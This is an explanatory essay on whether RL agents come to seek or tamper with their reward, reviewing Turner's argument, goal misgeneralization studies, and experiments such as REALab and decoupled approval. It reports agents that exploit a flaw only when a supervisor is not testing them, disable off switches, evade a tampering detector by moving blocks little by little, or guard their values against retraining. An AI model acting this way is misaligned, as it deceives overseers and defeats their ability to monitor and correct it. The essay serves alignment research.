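Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the best-known argument from exploration in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks training usually doesn't produce what he calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward.

Turner illustrates the convergence theorems with an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration passes the drug's value back, state by state, until the optimal policy is to travel there and take it. People don't learn like this, and nothing in their brains forces them to try the drug. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way and won't explore wireheading either. He concludes that the convergence theorems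 "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

Turner also imagines a cleaning robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press reinforces whatever led the robot to put the trash away. Suppose the robot later works out that the button reinforces it, and considers pressing the button itself. Its past training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash but has never reinforced a decision to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would want to press it.

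Turner is right that the theorem's conditions fail in any large environment. But those conditions guarantee that an algorithm will find the optimal policy, and an agent can find one particular override without meeting them, by trying the few actions that lead to it. Olds's rats found the lever after trying a tiny fraction of what a rat can do. The comparison with self-destruction is also weaker for agents that train in simulators, where they can die thousands of times and start again. And unlike self-destruction, pressing the override does the agent no harm.

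Turner considers that an agent might hit the button early in training, while exploring. His answer is to keep the button away from the agent until it can model what the button would do, much as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. This is sensible, but the absence of tampering then depends on the designer taking this precaution and knowing where all the buttons are.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, including REINFORCE and its popular refinement, PPO. He had originally said that the choice of algorithm might matter, but suggested that the main lessons applied generally, except to AIXI. He agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doesn't consider it a guide to what training produces.

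### Is there a gradient toward seeking reward?

In the comments on Turner's essay, Wei Dai suggested how training could produce a reward optimizer. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input. If it is curious, it may notice that this number varies with its behavior, and later ask whether it should try to increase the number. It might answer that this is a bad idea. But a slightly different agent that answered that it is a good idea would get more reward, so training would push the agent toward that answer.

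Quintin Pope replied that if the agent never tries answering "good", no gradient points in that direction. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, disagreed. He imagined a policy in which one parameter determines how hard the agent tries to get reward, and argued that the gradient would obviously increase it. Oliver Sourbut offered a way to reconcile the two views. With infinite exploration, he wrote, the gradient would push that way, but a gradient estimated from samples can't reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of generalization. He added that much of the point of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough, and that simulators with resets come close to letting an agent explore the alternatives it passed up.

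Pope and Gray describe different policies. If the policy is a table with a separate preference for each action in each state, Pope is right, and nothing that happens at the workstation changes the probability of pressing the button. Gray's parameter affects the agent's choices everywhere. If a higher setting makes the agent work more reliably at its workstation, training there will raise it, and the agent may then behave differently at a terminal it has never seen, without any experience of tampering. Denison and co-authors later looked for this kind of spread in language models, from milder exploits to tampering.

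Turner replied that if an agent already puts trash away because of simpler habits, trying harder to get reward wouldn't change what it does, so training would do little to strengthen that tendency. In the terminal example, an agent that already works on every step gains nothing at the workstation from a higher setting. Gray accepted this as a real reason but called it more contingent. He expected that someone could design a training schedule that encourages an agent to care about reward, and that someone would try. A schedule with many varied tasks might do this, since the simple habits differ from task to task while reward matters in all of them. Turner acknowledges this possibility in the essay, but adds that such training favors doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

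Gray also suspected that an agent would get hooked the first time it considered trying harder for reward. The jump from 5% to 57% shows how this could happen, at least when the agent carries out the plan and gets the reward.

### Agents that avoid the override on purpose

The agent might also stay away from the override deliberately, rather than by luck or because of a locked door. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that designers will want agents with enough foresight not to drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happens. Such an agent could also predict that a drug would change what it wants, and decide never to try it. If early training has made it care about the task, it has a reason to avoid any experience that would make it care about something else.

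Turner expects the same of a capable cleaning robot. It wouldn't press the button, because it would realize that pressing it would reinforce pressing it, and that a robot that cared about the button would stop putting trash away. The agent that optimizes its current reward function and foresees that its objective would change reasons the same way. But its designers built it to do so, whereas Turner's robot has to learn to care about trash during training, before it meets the button.

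Daniel Filan described a version of this story for an agent trained on human approval, and Turner endorsed it as plausible. Training first reinforces honest behavior. The agent then becomes able to recognize that tricking its supervisor would also bring approval, and it keeps its distance from any such action so that training never reinforces it. This distance matters if training still occasionally forces the agent to act at random. In the terminal example, three departures in a row take about 8,400 steps on average, but if the agent could stay six steps from the button, the average wait would be about 67 million steps.

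Filan himself doubted the story, because training in a complicated environment should reinforce trying new things in case they turn out to be good. Turner replied that the agent would refine this into trying new things that aren't obviously going to corrupt its values, much as people can be curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. The refined rule helps only if the agent can recognize a corrupting experience before having it, so it wouldn't stop the agent from pressing an unmarked button in an unfamiliar room, even if pressing it would corrupt the agent's values.

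Jacob Cannell raised a different objection in the thread. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can presumably also predict the reward, and he would expect a planner with that knowledge to pursue the reward. This follows if the planner chooses actions by their predicted reward, but not if it chooses them by how much trash they remove. Cannell and Turner therefore disagree about what the planner maximizes, which the ability to predict reward doesn't determine.

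Paul Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration would make an agent value the task unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly. These mismatches occur throughout ordinary work, so the agent can't avoid them by staying away from states where it could tamper. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler policies, could outweigh a small difference in reward. Exploration is a separate issue from which correlate of reward the agent comes to value, but deliberate avoidance works only if the agent comes to value the task.

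Byrnes was very unhappy about the prospect of agents that lock in their values before the programmers have got them right, and he didn't offer his argument as reassurance. An agent that protects its values from further training will also protect them if they are slightly wrong.

### Planners with a learned model

An agent that plans with a model of its environment can be drawn to a state it has never visited. It can learn from experience at the workstation what tends to bring reward, predict how much reward it would get at the terminal, and go there because of that prediction. Charlie Steiner made this point in a comment on Turner's essay. A designer can use the same reward signal to update the whole agent, or only to train a part that predicts reward for a planner. The agent with the planner will act much more like a maximizer.

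Suppose the planner knows the way to the terminal, perhaps from a floor plan, and predicts a reward of x per step once the override is on. It leaves for the terminal if x exceeds about 0.824. At that threshold the press is worth 81.6, the same value an untried press needed in the Q-learner's table. The planner's prediction depends on the rule it has learned from experience. If the rule is that finished work brings reward, it predicts 0 at the terminal and stays. If the rule is that reward is whatever number the terminal sends out, and the planner knows what the button does to that number, it predicts 1 and leaves on the first step, although it has never received a reward for tampering.

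Like Cohen's two hypotheses about the magic box, both rules fit everything the agent has seen. A Bayes-optimal agent would weigh them, but many planners act on a single prediction. If such a planner gives the override a 30% chance of working and averages this into a prediction of 0.3 per step, it stays at its workstation. But a Bayes-optimal agent that could turn back after a failure would try the override if it gave it more than a 15.6% chance of working. Because the planner ignores the value of information, it misses a chance to tamper as well as chances to learn useful things.

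Planners also differ in how much they rely on the model. Some look only a few steps ahead and then use a learned estimate of the value of the state they would reach. In the terminal example, a planner that looks two steps ahead from the workstation predicts only as far as the terminal with the override still off, and must use its value estimate for that state, which it has never visited. If that estimate is low because training never raised it, the planner stays away from the terminal, even though its model would correctly predict the reward one or two steps later.

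These agents fall outside the scope Turner later set for his essay, and they affect how widely his argument applies. Sourbut thought simple policy gradients were less likely than planning methods to lead to general AI, and mentioned the look-ahead in DeepMind's game-playing programs. Turner noted that pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning changes the starting point in ways he had not yet tried to analyze. Such a model may have read about reward buttons, so it can know what an override does without ever having used one.

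The boundary between the two kinds of agent is also less clear than the names of the algorithms suggest. Suppose a policy gradient trains a network in thousands of small offices, each with its highest-reward room in a different place, and the network receives its recent rewards as input. The policies that do well try several rooms, compare the rewards and settle in the best one. A network that has learned to do this can keep doing it after training ends. In an office with an override, it might try the terminal as just another room, even though the algorithm that trained it had no model and never sampled a press.

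### Different algorithms, different limits

Even when an agent tries everything, the result of endless training depends on the algorithm if something interferes with the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study environments in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor steps in. Maximizing total reward and solving the equation behind value iteration lead to the same policy in an ordinary MDP, but they can lead to different policies when actions are overridden.

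Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody interfered. Its update assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state, so it ignores the supervisor's interference. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the agent's next action instead of the best one, and they distinguish two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy chose and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring the supervisor. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, so it converges to a policy that takes future interference into account but ignores interference with the current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, take both current and future interference into account.

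Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that an agent can choose to do in a simulation or in reality, with a flaw in the reward function that it can exploit in either place. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3. The environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose 10% of the time. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The final column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

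| Algorithm | Place it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

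Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when the supervisor tests it and exploits the flaw otherwise. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Algorithms that don't plan around a supervisor's off switch can also fail to plan around harmful changes to their own behavior. In a small gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But in another gridworld, where drinking whisky earns a small reward and makes later actions erratic, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and the other two avoided it.

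The terminal example can also go either way. Suppose a supervisor at the terminal turns the agent around on 90% of its attempts to press the button. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives stays at its workstation, because making trips until one succeeds is worth only 76.6. A Q-learner that explores enough learns that a completed press is worth 99 and ignores that most attempts fail. It keeps going to the terminal until it gets through, which takes ten attempts on average. Here only the algorithm that ignores supervision tampers, although the supervisor gets about nine warnings first.

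If the supervisor blocks every attempt, the agent never carries out a press, so the entry for pressing keeps its starting value, as it does with the logs. Langlois and Everitt note that ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee convergence in such environments, because the theorem's conditions apply to the actions the agent carries out, not the ones it chooses.

The designer can also change the outcome by changing what the algorithm records. In the example with the 90% supervisor, the Q-learner ignores the blocked attempts because its records list them as decisions to go back. If the records instead listed each attempt as a press that led to the workstation, the supervisor would count as part of the environment. The Q-learner would then value leaving at about 79.6, slightly less than the 80 for working, and stay at its workstation.

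## What would a learned policy of limited capacity do?

A learned policy of limited capacity might tamper or might ignore the override. Which it does depends on how it generalizes to states it has never visited, and the reward it earned in training doesn't determine that.

The policy has no room to treat every state separately, so it has to extend what it learned to new states. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects in mazes, using images of 128 × 128 pixels. With three color values per pixel, each image consists of 49,152 numbers, and every episode has a new maze, so a table with one entry per image would almost always lack an entry for the image the agent was seeing. A neural network computes its action from features that many images share, such as the shape of an object. The same computation produces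 an action for every new image, and that action may not be the one the designer wants.

Training scores these answers only in the situations it includes. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that two settings of a network's parameters may score equally well in training and still behave differently elsewhere. Which one the designer gets depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favor some rules over others) and on chance, such as its random initial parameters.

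### A linear reward predictor

Suppose the agent in the terminal example is again a planner with a floor plan, and the door to the terminal stays locked during training. It learns to predict reward from two features:

predicted reward = w₁ × work + w₂ × display

"Work" is 1 while the agent does its job and 0 otherwise. "Display" is the number on a screen that shows the current reward in arbitrary units. It is s at the workstation, 1.25s with the override on (because the reward is then 1 instead of 0.8), and 0 elsewhere.

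At the workstation, any weights that satisfy w₁ + sw₂ = 0.8 predict the reward perfectly. The corridor adds no information, since both features and the reward are 0 there. But with the override on, the prediction is 1.25s × w₂, which is 0 if all the weight is on work and 1 if it is all on the display. Once the training error is zero, more training of the same kind can't narrow down the weights.

The learning algorithm picks one of these solutions anyway. Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the error times the value of that feature, so the display's weight changes s times as fast as the weight on work. If both start at zero, the error disappears when

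w₁ = 0.8/(1 + s²) and w₂ = 0.8s/(1 + s²)

The predicted reward under the override is then s²/(1 + s²). The planner multiplies this by 97.03 and tampers if the result exceeds the 80 it expects from working, which happens when s is above about 2.17.

| Display at the workstation (s) | Weight on work | Weight on display | Predicted reward under the override | Predicted value of tampering | What the planner does |
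|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 19.4 | Works |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 48.5 | Works |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 77.6 | Works |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 87.3 | Tampers |

The job, the override and the rewards are the same in every row. A designer who changed the units on the screen could raise s from 1 to 3 and turn an agent that works into one that tampers, even though both earn the same reward during training. Real networks have no single number like s, but they respond more strongly to some features than to others.

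The planner with s = 1 is also more dependable than the impatient optimal agent, which tampers if someone carries it into the corridor. If someone puts this planner at the terminal with the override already on, it expects 50 from staying and 79.2 from going back, so it leaves.

A predictor with room for only one feature can't split its weight between the display and work. If it keeps the display, with a weight of 0.8/s, it predicts a reward of 1 under the override, so the planner tampers at every s. If it keeps work, it predicts a reward of 0 under the override, and the planner never tampers. Both predictors are perfectly accurate at the workstation. A learner that keeps whichever feature needs the smaller weight would keep the display whenever s is above 1, so its threshold falls from 2.17 to 1.

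Under the override, the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0, so the prediction of 0.5 is equally far from both. It would be wrong to call this a simple mistake, because the two rewards are always equal at the workstation, and training there gives the predictor no evidence about which one it is supposed to predict.

### Goal misgeneralization

Trained networks have often relied on features that were only correlated with reward. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its reward was correct throughout training.

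*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using modified video games. In CoinRun, an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

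In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Even when the cheese could be anywhere within a region near the corner during training, the mouse still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large. A policy can therefore keep relying on a correlate of reward even if the correlate is sometimes wrong during training.

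Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had relied on color more than shape. In similar mazes, Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape. The ranking of these two simple features differed between experiments, so we can't infer from either one whether a network would rely on its work or on a reward display.

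In Keys and Chests, an agent used keys to open chests and received reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

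A learned reward predictor can confuse means and ends in a similar way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment in which agents played Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded the agent at the top of the ladder, where it was about to succeed. Success ended the game, but the agent could collect the predicted reward on the top rung repeatedly, so it stayed there.

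The CoinRun agent had two networks, one that chose actions (the actor) and one that estimated future reward (the critic), and they misgeneralized differently. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the end wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. A designer who used the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

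Researchers usually present these results as warnings, because the agents failed to pursue what the designers had rewarded. But the same kind of failure can prevent tampering. An agent that has learned to value finished work instead of its reward signal has misgeneralized with respect to observed reward, and it leaves the override alone. The CoinRun agent is only weak evidence that this will happen, because its reward was never among its inputs.

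Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its past reward as an input. It had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, and did far worse than a random policy. It could have responded to the penalties by exploring, but it had learned to rely on the partner.

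This agent shows that a policy with access to its reward need not use that reward to choose its actions. But the partner was never wrong in training, so the agent never had a reason to trust its reward over its partner. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their other examples to misgeneralize, so the collection is weak evidence of how often this happens.

One of those designed examples resembles the mixed weights of the linear predictor. An agent collects apples, which give reward, and shields, which only protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. When run for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, though not as eagerly as if they valued only shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as those trained on 200-step episodes.

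### Small, persistent gaps between reward and task

In the discussion of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano said he expects gradient descent to select, over time, for agents that pursue reward itself rather than its correlates. He argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world that chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task. Finnveden's point that an agent can almost always gain a little by predicting the human rater is a special case of this argument.

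Turner's counterargument starts from the case where an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches its goal. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and, if the goal is the only red object, for reaching red objects. This is correct, but it leaves open what happens when reward and reaching the goal occasionally don't coincide.

A small imperfection can matter a lot with the linear predictor. Suppose s = 1 and the rater is distracted on one step in a hundred, so the reward and the display are both 0 even though the agent works. The only weights that now fit every step are 0 for work and 0.8 for the display. With a step size of 0.1, each lapse moves about 5% of the remaining weight on work to the display. After about 20 lapses, or about 2,000 steps, the planner leaves for the override.

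Byrnes replied that other features of training could outweigh such a gap, and this can also be true for the linear predictor. One such feature is regularization, which in its simplest form penalizes large weights. If the training objective adds 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the average squared error, the weights settle at about 0.26 and 0.53, the predicted reward under the override stays at 0.66, and the planner keeps working however many lapses there are. A penalty one tenth as large would not be enough. Whether regularization outweighs a small gap therefore depends on numbers that designers usually choose for other reasons.

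Training that stops short of the optimum can also leave a gap unexploited. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with rewards scaled so that the total for an episode is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the rewarded goal and a proxy for it require different behavior in a fraction α of the training situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best one, it may accept this policy when α is no larger than ε. They prove only that such a policy exists, since they don't model inductive biases.

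They then varied α, the share of training made up of distinguishing situations, from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless α was around 10% in two of the games, or around 1% in the third. Training for much longer helped slightly in the third game. These networks were much less sensitive to rare mismatches than the linear predictor, which would eventually respond to any lapse rate, however small.

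For tampering, the rewarded goal is observed reward and the proxy is the task. The theorem then supports Turner if mismatches between reward and task are rare. The same reasoning applies to the gaps Finnveden describes, which are common but small, because training can detect only the average reward lost. Christiano's argument becomes stronger as training gets closer to the optimum, because smaller and smaller losses of reward start to matter.

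Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy for goal misgeneralization that would be harmful here. In their method, an adversary picks the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This finds rare situations where the proxy fails, and it usually made agents more likely to learn the rewarded goal. The method assumes that the reward in those situations is reliable. If the adversary could pick the terminal with the override on, an agent that went back to work there would fall 20.8 short of the best possible observed reward. The adversary would then keep choosing that situation, and training would teach the agent to tamper.

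### What varied tasks have in common

Gray's suggestion that a varied training schedule might encourage an agent to care about reward has a simple version in the linear predictor. Suppose that the agent trains on n jobs, each with its own work feature, but with the same display. Each job adjusts its own weight, while all of them adjust the display's. The predicted reward under the override becomes

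ns²/(1 + ns²)

At s = 1, the planner works if it has trained on four jobs or fewer and tampers if it has trained on five or more. The jobs don't have to contain any mismatch between reward and task.

But reward isn't necessarily the only thing the jobs have in common. Suppose the agent also has a general feature that is 1 whenever it is doing whatever job it was given. This feature gains weight from every job too, and the prediction becomes

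ns²/(1 + n + ns²)

At s = 1 the prediction stays below one half for any number of jobs, so the planner always works. As n grows, the prediction approaches s²/(1 + s²), the same as with a single job. This supports Turner's point that varied training favors doing the job as much as it favors seeking reward. The question is then whether the network has a concept of doing its job that is as general, and as easy to detect, as its reward.

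A 2026 forum post, *Physics of RL*, models the effect of variety on an agent that learns strategies. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on habits that suit that task. The expected reward in each environment is

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, and each skill is the average reward of that approach. Training raises p wherever reasoning about reward does better. It also improves each approach faster the more the agent uses it.

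In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts with an advantage and the local skill is slow to catch up, or if the agent gets better at reward-seeking fast enough. Adding environments strengthens whatever transfers between them. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer at all, reward-seeking dominates once there are enough environments, even if it was very rare at first. The *Physics of RL* post calls the smallest number of environments needed for this the critical diversity. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

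This result is about equations, and its author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task doesn't help the agent when it reasons about reward. One commenter suggested that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since an agent that knows what its grader rewards still has to be able to do it. If thinking about the grader adds nothing, training doesn't favor the extra step. Generality also isn't enough to make a pattern of thought reward-seeking, since arithmetic transfers across many environments too.

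Turner's best counterexample to the argument from variety is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness in every environment our ancestors lived in, yet produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. Langosco and colleagues explain that such proxies are simpler to pursue and give more frequent feedback. They also cite earlier work which found that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy. This is a problem for Christiano's assumption that aiming at reward earns more, at least for agents that aren't yet good at predicting it. The analogy is weaker for an agent that receives its reward as an input, because our ancestors couldn't observe their genetic fitness directly.

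### Goals learned earlier

Turner also expects the order of learning to matter. An agent will learn to put trash away before it can think about its reward process, and he doubts that later training would replace this goal. He expects any reward it comes to value later to be a secondary and relatively weak motive. The planner with s = 1 fits this description. Half of the reward it predicts for working comes from the display, but it leaves the override alone.

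The order of training also affects the linear predictor. Suppose the agent first trains with the display off and then with it on at s = 3. In the first stage, work gets a weight of 0.8. In the second, the agent already predicts its reward perfectly, so there is no error and the display gets no weight. The planner therefore predicts a reward of 0 under the override and keeps working.

If the stages are reversed, training with the display on brings the weights to 0.08 for work and 0.24 for the display. When the designer then switches off the workstation's display, the weight on work rises to 0.8, but the weight on the display stays at 0.24, because training doesn't change a feature's weight while the feature's value is 0. The planner still predicts 0.9 for the override, where the display works, so it tampers. The two agents have trained on the same two stages in opposite orders, and they predict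 the same reward for working with the display off.

Brown and Young found both effects in neural networks. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, for 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training in this part of the study had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young assigned each object a score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair an agent would more often reach first. They were right for about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

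Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agent put much less value on the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change what the agent pursued.

To explain this, Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables that change during training, and describe the change as repeated projection onto hyperplanes. The linear predictor works the same way. Each stage requires the weights to lie on a particular line, such as w₁ + 3w₂ = 0.8, and gradient descent moves them to the nearest point on that line. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane. Anything about the weights that the new stage doesn't require to change stays the same.

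These results support Turner's claim that early goals persist, but not his assumption that the early goal will be the task. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the solution an agent learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. If an agent's first strategies involve thinking about its grader, early training may reinforce those strategies instead of the goal of doing the task.

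Turner expects intelligent agents to protect most early goals, as his cleaning robot does when it avoids the button. The planner in the terminal example can't protect its goals this way because it doesn't predict how training will change its weights. An agent has to understand its own training before it can protect its goals, and until then those goals depend on what training happens to reinforce.

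### Tampering without valuing reward

Even if agents learn to pursue correlates of reward instead of reward itself, some correlates lead to tampering. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that gets reward when people prefer its code and merge it into their projects. It learns the goal of having people click the "merge" button. At first the best way to do this is to write useful code, but a much more capable version steals money and bribes people to click. The assistant doesn't need any concept of reward to do this, but it has still tampered with its reward, because the people who click are part of its reward process.

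Other correlates lead to interference that isn't reward tampering. An agent that values the number on its display could tape paper showing a larger number over the screen. Its observed reward wouldn't rise, and if training continued, the weight it places on the display would fall. In the terminal example, the override raises both the displayed number and the observed reward, so an agent that values either one will press the button.

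An agent may also reason about reward without tampering with it. *Physics of RL* defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually thinks about how to achieve reward and acts on those thoughts. This is looser than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. In the discussion, its author says that such a model might behave perfectly well outside training, for instance if it asked itself what a good grader would reward.

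An agent that cares only about its task might still seize control of its reward process. Quintin Pope, quoted by Turner, suggests that the cleaning robot would probably want control of the button to prevent anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The robot would keep putting trash away, but its trainer could no longer use the button to correct it.

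## What have experiments with trained systems found?

Trained agents learn to tamper with their reward when tampering is possible during training and earns them more reward. There is much less evidence on whether they tamper in situations they didn't encounter in training. In the best-known test, language models were first trained on tasks they could exploit in milder ways, and then tampered less than 1% of the time. Studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to what they think their grader rewards, but most of these studies didn't give the models a chance to tamper.

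How an experiment relates to the four idealizations depends on whether the agent could tamper during training, whether it did, and whether tampering earned it reward. Neither the simulations of AIXI-like agents nor the goal misgeneralization experiments tested whether training leads an agent to tamper, so they don't help here.

### Agents that can move their own reward

In REALab, a simulated world where the distance between two blocks records the reward, an agent can raise its reward by moving a block. Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the value the supervisor writes and the value the agent reads. They have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally knocking a block aside, so they recommend comparing every agent with a baseline.

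*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison in an apple-collecting task. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode. The paper counts an episode as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10. The baseline agent received its reward directly during training, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes, which is a rough estimate of how often agents do so by accident.

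| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reward delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

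The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Its results varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, so the 78% is approximate, but it is far above the accident rate. The agent's behavior was close to the optimal policy for a known environment. Tampering was a few moves away and gave far more reward than the apples, and the agent had many millions of steps to find it.

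The tampering detector was a second neural network, trained on labeled examples of tampering. When it detected tampering with high confidence, it penalized the agent and ended the episode. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to get around it by moving each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. An ordinary learning algorithm therefore found, by trial and error, the kind of way around a supervisor that an optimal agent would look for.

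### Asking about one action and taking another

The approval agents learn from a supervisor who rates how good an action is, including its later consequences. The agents therefore don't need to plan ahead, and their discount factor is zero. In the ordinary version, the supervisor rates the action the agent takes. If that action falsifies the rating, the agent learns from the false rating and becomes more likely to repeat the action.

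Decoupled approval breaks this connection. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose the supervisor at the terminal in the worked example rates going back 1 and pressing the button 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives on that step, and the agent presses half the time. With ordinary approval, pressing gets an observed rating of 10 and going back gets 1, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, half of the ratings for each action arrive on steps when the agent is pressing, so each action gets an average bonus of 5. Pressing then averages 5 and going back averages 6. The difference is still 1, as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to go back.

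Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients. If the supervisor's rating is d, the corruption is c and the agent asked about action k, the update is proportional to

(d + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

The agent draws k independently of the action it takes, so c is independent of k. Since the average of ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy is zero, the term with c averages to zero. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about.

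An override that replaces the rating with a fixed number violates this assumption. In the example, if pressing set every rating to 1, the difference between the two actions' average ratings would shrink from 1 to 0.5 if the agent pressed half the time, and to 0 if it always pressed. It would be worse if the agent flattered its supervisor into preferring flattery, because she would then rate some actions more generously than others.

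In the experiment, much of the reduction in tampering came from removing long-term planning. Even without decoupling, approval agents tampered in 26% or 18% of episodes, compared with 78% for the standard agent. They interfered with a block only if collecting apples brought them next to it, much as the impatient agent with γ = 0.9 stays at its workstation but presses the button if someone takes it to the terminal. Decoupling further reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the accident rate.

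The Q-learning version also has to correct for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, although the supervisor's ratings were the same. The results depend on an unusually good supervisor, since the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from its true rewards. Approval is useful only if the supervisor can foresee an action's consequences.

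### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting also tested their case of a model that grades itself, using two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The grades ran from 0 to 1. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the model's reward, so inflating it was wireheading. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward was the answer's true score. In the control condition, it only answered. Each training run lasted 500 rounds of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method.

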